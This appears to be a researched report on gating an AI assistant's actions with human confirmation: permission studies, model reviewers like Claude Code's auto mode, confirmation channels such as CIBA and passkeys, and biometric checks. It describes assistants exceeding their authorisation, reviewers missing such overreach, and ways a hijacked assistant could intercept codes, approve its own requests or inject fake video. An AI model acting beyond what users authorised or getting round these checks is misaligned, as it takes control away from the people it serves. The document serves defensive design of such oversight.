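Asking the user to confirm every action requires no judgement about risk, but it uses the most attention. Turan simulated a reviewer whose attention declines with use. Sending every action to that reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both figures are high because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and the comparison depends on the assumed decline in attention.

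Fixed thresholds are easy to inspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical set, in which the assistant asks for confirmation if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than an autonomous spending limit. Ordinary code can apply the last two rules consistently. The first depends on an estimate of success, and a misled assistant may be confidently wrong. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the user, so a €250 limit may suit the studio but be far too high for a student.

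In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. The commercial products mostly offered either frequent prompts or a model reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find and opened Gmail without asking.

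User-written rules seem to avoid this choice because the user decides once, in her own terms, and the gateway applies that decision to every later action.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

In August 2026 Ting Yan tested that idea on US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised the simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already cleared eight actions, and participants decided the other ten. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Yan analysed 113 people after preregistered exclusions.

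| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setup | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

In Yan's adjusted analysis, people with their own rules blocked the least overreach: 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than those with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Completion rates for the required actions stayed high in all three groups. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action, but the 13-second saving in total time could easily be due to chance.

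Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

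Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped an unrequested $25 lounge pass, but also the $35 airport ride that the task required. That reason doesn't apply to private information, where both actions in the simulated day were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the task required. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, and 17 of those 23 agreed when asked to let the assistant read their private messages. In 56 cases, participants received a prompt about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

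It is unclear from the study why people with their own rules approved so many of the prompts. Some of the gap may reflect who saw the prompts, since anyone who had chosen "never" was no longer asked. But this can't account for their lower overall blocking rate, because automatic refusals count as blocked. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users whether they felt in control would not have revealed the difference.

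These results come from one simulated day that took about eleven minutes and put no real accounts, money or data at risk. Yan decided which actions were overreach, and a real traveller might have welcomed the $12 insurance that Yan counted as a violation. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the own-rules group alone. The initial randomised sample gives a similar result, with 25.0 points less overreach blocked than when people had to approve each action, but it has only 16 people in the own-rules group. No ethics board reviewed the study because Yan had no access to one, but participants gave informed consent.

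Narrower rules might do better than four broad categories. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone. The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their descriptions. This method failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

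The study also gives a rough check on the decision rule. People who saw every action refused 59.6% of the overreach, which is close to the assumed d of 0.6. They also refused 5.9% of the required actions. If correcting a wrongly refused payment takes €5 worth of time, those refusals add about €0.30 to c, more than the 20 seconds do. This raises the break-even amount from €283 to about €775.

### Letting a second model filter the requests

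Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model reviewer. Read-only actions and edits inside the current project run without review. For everything else, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

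In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had done more than the user authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. The studio owner's assistant could make the same mistake by treating a request to pay the printer as permission for a monthly payment.

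Vague requests make it harder to decide which actions need confirmation. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), outside testing found that auto mode missed up to 81% of unauthorised actions, and that 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer. These results come from hard cases on an early version, and everyday use should produce fewer misses.

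Judging model review fairly also requires knowing how often the people it replaces catch dangerous actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether users catch them. Anthropic ran a similar test before making auto mode the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each did some coding work in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual. But if d were 0.136, the break-even payment in the first example would be €1,250 rather than €283.

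The same figures suggest that people may not reliably catch what the reviewer misses. The reviewer missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The testers had been answering routine prompts throughout the session, so someone who is rarely asked might do better, but Anthropic did not test that. In a 22 October update, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, but its published results cover only Claude Code.

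A reviewer may also share the assistant's weaknesses. If an assistant makes an error in one action out of a hundred and the reviewer independently misses a tenth of those errors, one action in a thousand is an error that gets through. But if the same sentence misleads both models, the reviewer adds almost no protection. Auto mode's reviewer is a Claude model, so Anthropic limits what it can see. It reads the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the assistant's explanations or the files and web pages the assistant has read. This prevents the assistant from persuading the reviewer and keeps planted text from reaching it directly, but the reviewer often cannot tell where a detail came from. In the studio's case, it would see a request to pay the printer and a payment of €480 to some account, with no sign that the account number came from an altered invoice.

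Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences with 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about model review. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with OpenAI's own reviewer, so the reviewer missed roughly three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and suggests malicious software packages as one attack to try.

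A reviewer who sees only the text of an action can also miss what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, hid destructive code inside tools that an ordinary request told a coding assistant to run. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of these tasks with six existing systems. The researchers' system first runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the reviewer what changed, and undoes the command if the reviewer objects. This system reduced the figure to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. A gateway can't test a bank transfer this way, because the money would leave the account. But it can open an attachment before sending it and find, for example, that a file called "totals" contains the client list.

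Model review can also be hard for the user to see. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes acted without their approval, for example to create an email draft. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

Given these misses, a reviewer is safer when it can add confirmation requests but not cancel those that fixed rules require. The studio owner would always confirm a new payee, a large sum or a payment that breaks the cumulative limit, and the reviewer would check the remaining actions for problems. She could still approve an action she should refuse. In Yan's study, the ten actions the model referred to participants included all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved nearly half of them.

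## Sending the confirmation through a separate channel

When the gateway requires the studio owner to confirm a payment, it has to send the request through a channel where the assistant can't read, trigger or answer messages. Otherwise, the assistant could read a confirmation code and use it, or answer a prompt to approve its own payment.

Who triggers a confirmation is less clear-cut, because each one starts with an action the assistant proposed. The gateway should decide whether to send a prompt, how to word it and where to send it. If the assistant makes these choices, it can describe a theft as a routine payment or keep sending prompts until the owner accepts one.

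### Six ways to ask

| Channel | Can the assistant read it? | Can it trigger it? | Can it answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" typed in the chat | Yes | Yes, and it writes the question | Yes, by reporting a "yes" she never typed |
| Code by email | Yes, if it can read the mailbox | Often, by starting a login or payment | Yes |
| Code by SMS | Only if her texts also appear on a device it controls | Often, in the same way | Only if it can read the code |
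| Code from an authenticator app | Only once she types it | It can ask her for one | Only if she types the code where it can read it |
| Push notification on her phone | No, unless it has access to the phone | Yes, repeatedly, without a limit | No, unless it controls the phone |
| Passkey prompt on her phone | No, unless it has access to the phone | Often, by starting a login or payment | No, if the phone demands her fingerprint, face or PIN |

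None of these channels prevents unwanted confirmation requests. The gateway has to prevent them by being the only software that can send requests and by limiting how many it sends.

When the owner types "yes" in the chat, the assistant receives her answer and passes it to the gateway. A button that sends her click straight to the gateway is safer, unless the assistant controls her computer and can click the button itself.

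Email doesn't work as a separate channel because the studio's assistant can search the owner's mailbox. She could use a second mailbox for codes, but it would stay separate only as long as she never connected the assistant to it or forwarded its mail to the first.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-63B-4, sets out the current American rules for login. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* bans services from using email for out-of-band authentication. The ban doesn't cover codes used to check that an email address works or to recover an account. NIST wrote these rules for logging in, not for approving an assistant's payments, but a code in a shared mailbox is just as weak for either purpose.

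NIST still allows codes by text message or phone call, but these are the only methods it classes as "restricted", because they use the telephone network. A service that uses them must offer an alternative, explain the risks and have a plan for replacing them. Before sending a code, the service should also check for signs that someone has moved the number to another SIM card. If an assistant acts on the account, the service must also consider where the texts appear, because an assistant that controls the owner's laptop can read any phone messages displayed there.

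An authenticator app calculates a short-lived code on the phone, so there is no message for the assistant to intercept. But if the user types the code into the chat, or into a web page the assistant controls, a hijacked assistant can use it for a different payment. NIST does not count such codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties a typed code to the session the user meant it for.

A push approval goes from the phone to the service without passing through the assistant. NIST no longer accepts the version in which the user compares a number on two screens and taps "approve", because people may tap without comparing. Instead, the user must read a code on one device and enter it on the other. The assistant may be able to read a code that the phone shows and the user types into the computer, but it gains nothing by seeing a code that the computer shows and the user types into the phone.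 Even then, a matching code proves only that the prompt belongs to this session. A hijacked assistant could display the right code next to a false description of the payment.

With a passkey, the owner has no code to copy. The service sends a random challenge, and her phone signs it with a key after she touches the sensor or enters a PIN. The key works only for the web address it was created for, so a fake website can't obtain a signature that the real service would accept. Many passkeys synchronise between devices, though, so the prompt could appear on the laptop where the assistant is working. A key that cannot leave the phone avoids this, but she then needs a second key in case she loses the phone.

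### A CIBA request, step by step

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for starting a request on one device and having the user approve it on another. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out the final version for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. Some developer pages wrongly identify CIBA as RFC 9126, a different OAuth standard called Pushed Authorization Requests.

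CIBA's designers were thinking of call centres, bank counters and petrol pumps, where the device that starts the request may not be under the user's control. An assistant is in much the same position, and Auth0 now lists AI agents among the possible initiators. In the running example, the gateway starts the request, the bank's login service handles it and the owner's phone is the approving device:

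1. The gateway sends an encrypted request directly to the bank and proves its own identity, preferably with a cryptographic key. Nothing passes through the owner's browser, where the assistant might change it.
2. The request identifies the owner by exactly one hint. The hint can be a plain identifier such as a customer number, an identity token that the bank issued earlier, or another token containing her identifier.
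3. The request can include a binding message, a short text that appears on both the computer and the phone so that she can match them.
4. The bank checks the request and immediately returns a request identifier, which is a long random string, along with the time at which the request will expire.
5. The bank notifies her phone, authenticates her there and displays the request.
6. She approves or refuses.
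7. The gateway receives the result in the way it chose when it registered with the bank. In poll mode, it asks the bank every few seconds. In ping mode, the bank tells the gateway that a result is ready, and the gateway collects it. In push mode, the bank sends the access token straight to the gateway.

Polling is the simplest choice because the gateway doesn't need an address that the bank can contact, and the delay hardly matters at the default interval of five seconds. Push mode needs the most care because the gateway doesn't have to prove its identity to receive the token, so an error in the registered address could deliver the token to someone else.

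In Auth0's description, the assistant's own backend sends the request. This is safe only if the backend is ordinary code and the model can't make it change the wording or the recipient. The backend is then acting as the gateway. Auth0 also limits CIBA to first-party applications, those run by the organisation that owns the accounts, so the studio owner's outside assistant could not start a request at a bank that uses Auth0. The bank's own software would have to start it.

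The binding message protects against an attack described in *CIBA*, a note from the standard's working group. A fraudster starts a request at the same moment as a genuine one, using the same customer's identifier. If both requests are for similar access, the customer can tell them apart only by comparing the messages on her two devices. The note suggests using a QR code instead when relying on that comparison is too risky. NIST has stopped accepting this kind of comparison for logins. Comparing messages also doesn't help if a hijacked assistant started the request, because the messages will match.

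### What the request says about the payment

The owner needs to see the payment itself. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for describing permissions in detail, can add the payment's details to a CIBA request in separate fields. A simplified request for the printer's invoice might contain:

```
login_hint: customer-2291
binding_message: K7QF
requested_expiry: 300
authorization_details:
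  type: payment
  amount: 480.00 EUR
  from_account: studio current account
  to_account: [full account number from the payment]
  payee: [name supplied with the payment]
  reference: Invoice 1047
```

Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* includes a similar example for a transfer of $2,500. The user's phone displays the transfer details, and if the user approves, the details come back with the access token. The service making the payment can then compare them with the payment it is asked to make. Without these details, the token might show only that the user had allowed a payment.

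The binding message in Auth0's example, "Confirm payment of 2500", is easy to read but contains no random value, so a fraudulent request for the same amount could carry an identical message. Fernandez and colleagues recommend a random value such as the "K7QF" above, and the payment fields can give the readable description.

Auth0 treats each CIBA request as new and does not store the user's consent, so approving Wednesday's invoice does not approve Thursday's. However, the access token issued after an approval can remain valid after the task is done. One example response in Auth0's *Email Notifications with CIBA* contains a token valid for 24 hours, while the tokens in the examples from Fernandez and colleagues last two minutes. For a single payment, a developer should choose the shorter time and not request a refresh token, which would let the software get more access tokens without asking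 the user again.

The CIBA standard lets the provider choose how to notify the user, so a system can follow it and still not send the confirmation through a separate channel. WSO2's *Configure CIBA grant* lists email, SMS and an "external" option. With the external option, the identity service gives the approval link to the application that made the request, and that application has to deliver it to the user. Transmit Security's *Authenticate for customer service* describes a similar choice. This suits a call centre that wants to send its own messages. But if the application is the assistant, it receives the link to its own approval page, and if it also controls a browser where the user is logged in, it may be able to approve the request. Turning off the external option for any application that a model can influence fixes this, but the identity service then has to run the messaging and pay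 for it.

### Expiry, refusal and unwanted requests

Under CIBA, the gateway can ask for a time limit on each request, but the bank sets the actual one. The standard has separate error codes for a request that expired and one that the user refused. If the request expired, the gateway can reasonably ask once more, since the user may not have seen the prompt. If the user refused, the gateway should block the payment and stop the assistant from proposing it again in slightly different words.

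Some products make this distinction harder. Auth0's guides show the same error for a refusal and an expired request, with a description saying that the user denied the request "or it has been expired". The gateway can usually distinguish the two by timing each request, because an error that arrives well before the deadline is probably a refusal. An error close to the deadline is ambiguous, and it is safer to treat it as a refusal, although the owner will occasionally have to restart a payment because she missed the confirmation request.

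Retries also need a limit, to avoid consent exhaustion. Auth0 sends a user at most five email requests a minute, which protects the mail system more than the person. The owner could still receive 25 requests in five minutes. Ping Identity has developers set a daily limit on notifications per user. For the studio, one retry per payment and a handful of requests a day would probably be enough, though some legitimate payments would have to wait on an unusually busy day.

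A stranger who knows a customer's phone number or email address could use it to send her CIBA prompts. To guard against this, the provider can require a user code, a secret other than her password that she shares with the provider. The application must ask her for the code before each request and must not store it. The provider does not send a prompt without the right code.

The user code doesn't suit assistants well. If the owner types it in the chat, a hijacked assistant can save and reuse it. Typing it on a page that only the gateway can read works, but she has to be at the computer before the prompt can reach her phone, and much of the point of using an assistant is that she can be somewhere else. Fernandez and colleagues consider the code unnecessary for applications that already have a secure session with the user. Most gateways can establish one, and the bank can refuse requests from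 software that can't.

### When the owner is asleep or offline

Suppose the assistant gets to the printer's invoice at 2 a.m., while the studio's owner is asleep. The confirmation request expires after five minutes, so the printer isn't paid. Raising the time limit to eight hours would give the owner until 10 a.m. to respond.

On Auth0, giving users more time to approve a request can undo the separation of channels. According to Auth0's *Configure Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*, a system with both phone notifications and email enabled sends requests that expire within 300 seconds to the phone and longer ones, of up to 72 hours, by email. It also uses email for users who have not enrolled a phone. Auth0 recommends phone notifications, and developers have to enable email deliberately. Once they have, raising the expiry time above 300 seconds sends the approval request to the mailbox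 that the assistant reads.

The email links to an approval page, which asks the user to log in only if her browser has no active session. An assistant with access to her email and logged-in browser could open the link and approve the request. A developer can require another authentication factor on that page, but leaving email disabled is simpler.

A better remedy is for the gateway to hold the payment overnight and send an ordinary notice that something needs her attention. When she opens the notice in the morning, the gateway starts a new five-minute approval request on her phone. NIST likewise treats an out-of-band login as invalid if the user doesn't complete it within ten minutes. Holding the payment delays it by some hours, and before requesting approval the gateway has to check that the payment is still due and that its details haven't changed.

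If the user's phone has no connection, she can't receive a prompt, but an authenticator app can still produce a code that she could type into the gateway's own page on a computer. The payment details would then appear only on that computer, where an assistant that controls the browser might alter them, so the gateway should accept these codes only for smaller payments or familiar payees.

### When a price will not wait

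Some actions cannot wait until morning, such as when the owner asks the assistant to book a train to a trade fair and the seller holds a €210 fare for ten minutes. The gateway should make the approval expire early enough to complete the purchase before the fare does. On an Auth0 system with both channels enabled, an approval request that lasts eight minutes would go by email. It would be better for the gateway to send a five-minute request to the phone and, if that expires, a shorter second one.

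If she is often unavailable, she can give a standing approval, which permits a limited class of actions in advance. For example, she could allow any ticket on that route and day for up to €230. The assistant can then buy without another prompt, but a misled assistant could choose a bad train or spend the full €230. A refundable booking would also give her time to decide, but it may cost more, and someone has to cancel it in time if she says no.

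If the fare rises to €225 while she is looking at a request for €210, her approval should not cover the new price unless she had already set a limit of at least €225. She may have to approve twice, and may lose the seat in between.

### When the phone is gone

Whoever finds a lost phone may be able to approve payments, and the owner can't. NIST tells services to assume that someone else has the lost device and to suspend or remove it promptly. It also makes reporting a loss easier than logging in by requiring only one factor, such as a password. Someone who knows the owner's password could therefore disable the phone out of malice, but NIST considers that less serious than leaving a stolen device active.

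While the phone is suspended, the gateway should hold high-risk actions rather than send the prompts by email. The owner will need another way to approve them. NIST recommends at least two separate means of authentication, so she might enrol a tablet or keep a hardware security key in a drawer. The backup takes money or effort to set up, and it is another device that someone could steal.

If she has no backup, she has to recover the account, which can be the weakest part of the arrangement. Although NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication, it allows services to send recovery codes by email. If a service has never checked a user's identity documents, one emailed code can be enough to recover the account. The studio's cloud storage may well be such an account. A hijacked assistant could request a recovery code, read it in the mailbox and pass it to a thief. The thief could enrol his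 own phone and approve a request to share the client ledger.

NIST requires services to notify the user when someone recovers an account or adds a device. But an assistant that can read and delete mail can also remove the notice, so services also need to send it to a second address. NIST requires services to support at least two addresses. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send the notice by post.

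The owner can keep a recovery code on paper, where the assistant can't read it, or name a trusted person to receive one. Her bank, which has presumably checked her identity before, can check it again. The gateway can also stop a newly enrolled phone from approving high-risk actions for a day or two, so that she has time to react to the notice. All of these measures make recovery slower for the real owner. Paper gets lost, the trusted person may be on holiday, and the delay would stop an owner who has just bought a new phone from paying an urgent bill.

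### When the assistant runs on the same phone

The separation can also fail if the assistant runs on the phone that receives the prompts. NIST counts a channel as separate "even if it terminates on the same device", as long as the device does not leak information between the channels without the user's participation. NIST was writing about logins, but the condition is also useful for assistants. An assistant app that can see only its own window can meet it, but one that can read notifications, see the screen and tap buttons in other apps cannot. Neither can an assistant on a laptop that can display and control the owner's phone.

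The most reliable remedy is to send approvals to a device the assistant cannot reach, such as a second phone, but then the owner has to carry it. She can also refuse the assistant permission to read notifications and control other apps. This is free to set up but makes the assistant much less useful, since it can no longer operate her other apps.

If she wants one phone and a capable assistant, the approval must require something that software cannot supply by tapping the screen. NIST requires this kind of check to be separate from unlocking the phone. A fingerprint, for example, would stop an assistant that can press "approve" but can't touch the sensor. The assistant could still read the prompt or cover it with a misleading screen, unless the phone prevents apps from doing so.

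## What a fingerprint or face check proves

The request to pay €480 arrives on the studio owner's phone. She presses her finger to the sensor, and the bank receives a signed response that it treats as her approval. People take such a response as proof of as many as five claims, but each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the device | A sensor or button that registers the touch | Anyone holding the phone can touch it |
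| The enrolled user passed a check | A matching fingerprint or face, or the right PIN | Her partner has also enrolled a finger, or knows the PIN |
| The sample came from a living person at that moment | A liveness check, and a camera feed that nobody has replaced | A good mask or a faked video passes |
| That person meant to authenticate | A deliberate act for each request, such as pressing a button | She pressed it out of habit |
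| That person agreed to this action | A screen with the true details, and an approval valid only for them | She didn't read the screen, or someone was pressuring her |

Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* gives an example of a system that merges these claims. An assistant is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches an employee's face to her stored template and labels the transfer "human-approved". The match doesn't show that she was there, because someone could have replayed an old recording, and it doesn't show that she chose that file or that recipient.

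### What a passkey reports

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys. W3C, the web's main standards body, published the third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), as a formal Recommendation on 25 August. The standard defines two checks, user presence and user verification. User presence establishes only that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. User verification means the device checked a PIN, password or biometric before using the key. The device reports both as yes-or-no flags in the response it signs.

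By default, the device verifies the user if it can, but a response that shows only presence is still acceptable. For payments, a bank should require verification and reject any response without the flag that confirms it. The flag doesn't show which method the device used, so the bank still can't tell a fingerprint from a PIN.

Verification also doesn't tell the bank who the person is. According to W3C, two verified responses from one passkey show that the same user gave both, but everyone who shares a device counts as the same user.

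The bank can trust the verification flag only as much as it trusts the device that sets it. WebAuthn allows passkeys that exist entirely in software, and a malicious program could set the flag without any person involved. When a passkey is first registered, the bank can ask for an attestation, a signed statement of the device's origin and type, and accept only hardware it trusts. W3C also tells services not to rely on verification the first time a passkey reports it, and recommends asking for another, equally strong check at that point.

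### Why showing a face is not agreeing

NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for evidence that a user meant to authenticate, which she gives by doing something for each request. This is meant to stop malware from using her credential without her knowledge. Putting a finger on a sensor is usually deliberate, but a phone's front camera can capture her face while she is reading the news. NIST therefore requires an explicit step in those cases, such as tapping a button on the screen or pressing a physical button on the device (Temoshok et al.). If the assistant controls the phone, only the physical button shows intent, because the assistant could tap the screen itself.

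A user can mean to authenticate without agreeing to a payment. W3C defines user consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, and a touch cannot show that the user did either. The device also signs the data it receives without examining it, so the signature covers the payment only if the system included the payment's details in that data.

### A match on the phone

With a passkey, the biometric stays on the owner's phone:

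1. At setup, she enrols a fingerprint on the phone. The phone creates a pair of keys for her bank, keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
2. When a payment needs approval, the bank sends the phone a random challenge.
3. The phone asks for her fingerprint and compares it with the template it holds.
4. If they match, the phone signs the challenge and the flags with the private key.
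5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It receives no fingerprint, and no record of how close the match was.

### A match on a server

The other design sends her face to a provider. iProov, a British company that sells face checks to banks and governments, is the best-documented example:

1. At setup, she gives the provider an image of her face, from which it makes a template.
2. When a payment needs approval, her phone opens a page or app that uses the front camera.
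3. The screen lights her face with a sequence of colours that is different each time. iProov calls this a "one-time biometric".
4. The phone sends the images to the provider.
5. The provider's software checks that the light reflects as it would from living skin, that the colours are the ones it has just sent, and that the face matches the template.
6. The provider tells the bank whether she passed.

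The random colours do the same job as the random challenge in the passkey design, since yesterday's recording would show the wrong sequence.

| | Match on the phone | Match on a server |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A signature and a few status flags | Images of her face and data about the phone |
| Who stores the template | The phone | The provider, along with those of its other users |
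| What the approval is tied to | A passkey, and anyone who can unlock it | The face that someone enrolled |
| What it depends on | The phone's sensor and software, and who else can unlock it | The provider's matching and liveness checks, and a genuine camera feed |
| If she loses the phone | She needs a backup passkey | She can use another phone |

If her partner had enrolled a finger on her phone and used it to approve a payment, a server match would catch this but the phone would not. Another advantage, according to *iProov Face Verifier* from the UK government's Digital Marketplace, is that the service runs in the cloud and needs no particular hardware.

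That convenience conflicts with the American login rules. Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, so a selfie taken on any available device would not be enough alone. They also recommend matching on the user's device, because an attack on a central system can affect many more people. A bank could meet the requirement by asking for a passkey as well as a selfie, but approval would take longer.

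### How often the checks go wrong

NIST's guidelines set limits for three kinds of error. Designers must meet the first limit and should aim to meet the other two. These limits are not measured results for any particular phone or product.

| Error | Limit | Test condition |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger matches | 1 in 10,000 attempts or better | The stranger presents his own face or finger and makes no effort to imitate the user |
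| The real user fails | Under 5% of attempts | The enrolled user makes a genuine attempt |
| A fake passes | Under 7% of attempts | An impostor presents an imitation of the user, such as a photo or mask, to the sensor |

At a 5% rejection rate, 50 of every 1,000 genuine approvals fail on the first attempt. If the studio owner confirms three payments a week, she will have to try again seven or eight times a year. If failures were random, a second attempt would reduce them to 2.5 per 1,000. But the same 5% average could come from 50 people in every 1,000 whose fingerprints the sensor can never read, and trying again wouldn't help them.

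A thief with a stolen phone gets several tries at the fingerprint or face check. Temoshok and colleagues allow up to 50 consecutive failed attempts, or 100 if the system can detect fakes, with delays after the first few. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger's chance of matching within 50 attempts is at most about 1 in 200.

Fakes are a bigger concern. At the 7% limit, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 52% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, a mask that has failed once will probably fail again, and a good system should be well below the limit. Even so, the calculation shows why the false-match rate is the wrong figure to use for a deliberate attack. Temoshok and colleagues make the same point in explaining why they restrict biometrics, and they ban voice matching altogether.

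### When the phone accepts a PIN instead

Services that follow NIST's rules must always offer an alternative to biometrics, usually a PIN. The rules require a PIN to have at least four digits, recommend six, and allow ten wrong guesses in a row. Within that limit, a thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit one, so by this measure a PIN is no weaker than a fingerprint.

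The risk comes from people who already know the PIN, such as the owner's partner or a thief who watched her type it before taking the phone. An assistant that can operate the phone might also find the PIN in her notes and enter it, unless the phone blocks software from doing so. Gervais argues that the fallback needs controls suited to the action it approves. A bank can't use WebAuthn's flag alone to set different limits for PINs, so it would need to ask for a separate proof, such as a second passkey on a hardware key, before a large payment to a new account.

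### When the wrong person has enrolled

A biometric check compares a person with whoever enrolled, so it can't correct a mistake made at enrolment. Microsoft's *Beyond credentials verifying the human* (2026), which promotes iProov's product, reports that operatives from US-sanctioned countries got into more than 300 companies using deepfake filters in video interviews. If a company then issued one of them a passkey, the impostor would pass every later fingerprint check because the enrolled fingerprint would be their own.

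A thief can also take over an existing account and enrol their own face or fingerprint. Microsoft links Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks help desks, to more than 120 intrusions and $115 million in ransoms. If a thief can persuade a help desk to register a new phone or face, the quality of the sensor doesn't matter. Before accepting a replacement face, a provider should compare it with the old template or with an identity document it has already checked.

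### Injected and synthetic video

A presentation attack shows the camera something such as a photo, a mask or another screen. An injection attack replaces the camera's signal with a file or with video that software generates during the check. Light reflected from real skin is good evidence only if the images come from a real camera. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require a system that matches samples centrally to authenticate the sensor or the device before capturing a sample, and to protect the connection.

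Independent evidence is available for one product. The FIDO Alliance's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that iProov's Dynamic Liveness passed an injection-attack evaluation by Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, at Level 2 ("High") of the European standard CEN TS 18099. The announcement gives no error rate, and passing one evaluation is weak evidence of resistance to attacks that appear afterwards.

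An assistant that can generate a video of the owner's face could feed it into a face check, and the owner's photos are probably in the files it can read. The protection therefore depends on detecting the injected video, which is the part Ingenium tested. Andrew Bud, iProov's chief executive, goes too far when he argues in a company announcement that a face check protects approvals from AI because "agents will never have faces".

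### Coercion and deception

A fingerprint check gives the same response whether the owner is acting willingly, is forced to put her finger on the sensor, or is being talked through a payment by a fraudster on the phone. Microsoft cites the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million after a deepfake video call, as a case where existing controls failed to verify the human. But the employee who made the transfers was real, so a face check on him would have succeeded. Only a check on the supposed colleagues in the call could have exposed the fraud.

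Veriff (2026), another identity company, launched a product in November that looks for signs of coaching or force in video and audio of the whole session. The company claims more than 98% accuracy but does not describe the test or define accuracy. Suppose the product detects 98% of coerced approvals and wrongly flags 2% of free ones, and that one approval in 1,000 is coerced. Out of 10,000 approvals, it would flag about 10 coerced approvals and 200 free ones. Roughly one alarm in 21 would be real, so a bank could treat an alarm as a reason to delay a payment and call the customer, but not as proof of coercion.

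### People whom the check rejects

Manual work can wear down fingerprints, and injuries or disabilities can make it hard to hold a phone in front of the face. NIST requires systems to meet the false-match limit in every demographic group, but it does not set that condition for the 5% rejection target. It also requires one fixed threshold for everyone. A system could therefore meet the target on average while rejecting one group far more often than another.

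The alternative to a fingerprint or face check has to be able to approve the same actions. If the studio owner could confirm new payees only with a selfie, and the selfie kept failing, she couldn't pay a new supplier. A hardware key with a PIN would let her do so, though with some inconvenience and no evidence of a living face. Gervais suggests measuring completion, errors, delay and comprehension along with resistance to attack. A bank could use the results to see whom its check excludes.

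### The privacy objection to server matching

A provider that matches faces on its servers has to hold face data on many people. If thieves steal that data, account owners can't replace their faces as they could a passkey. Temoshok and colleagues note that there are technical ways to make stolen templates useless, but these methods are not widely available.

The check can also collect data other than the face. In the privacy notice for its own app, iProov lists motion-sensor readings, camera settings, the phone's model and identifier and, if a service requests it, the user's location. According to the notice, none of these except the location is personal data. That is debatable for the phone's identifier, which can single out one person's device. If the owner approves payments often, the provider could also build up a record of when they make them.

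iProov's reply is partly legal. iProov says that it complies with European and British data-protection law, which it describes as the highest level of privacy protection in the world. iProov's *Trust Services Practice Statement* (2026) adds that its liveness services come with a conformity assessment under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. These rules limit what the company may do with the data, but they don't remove the central store.

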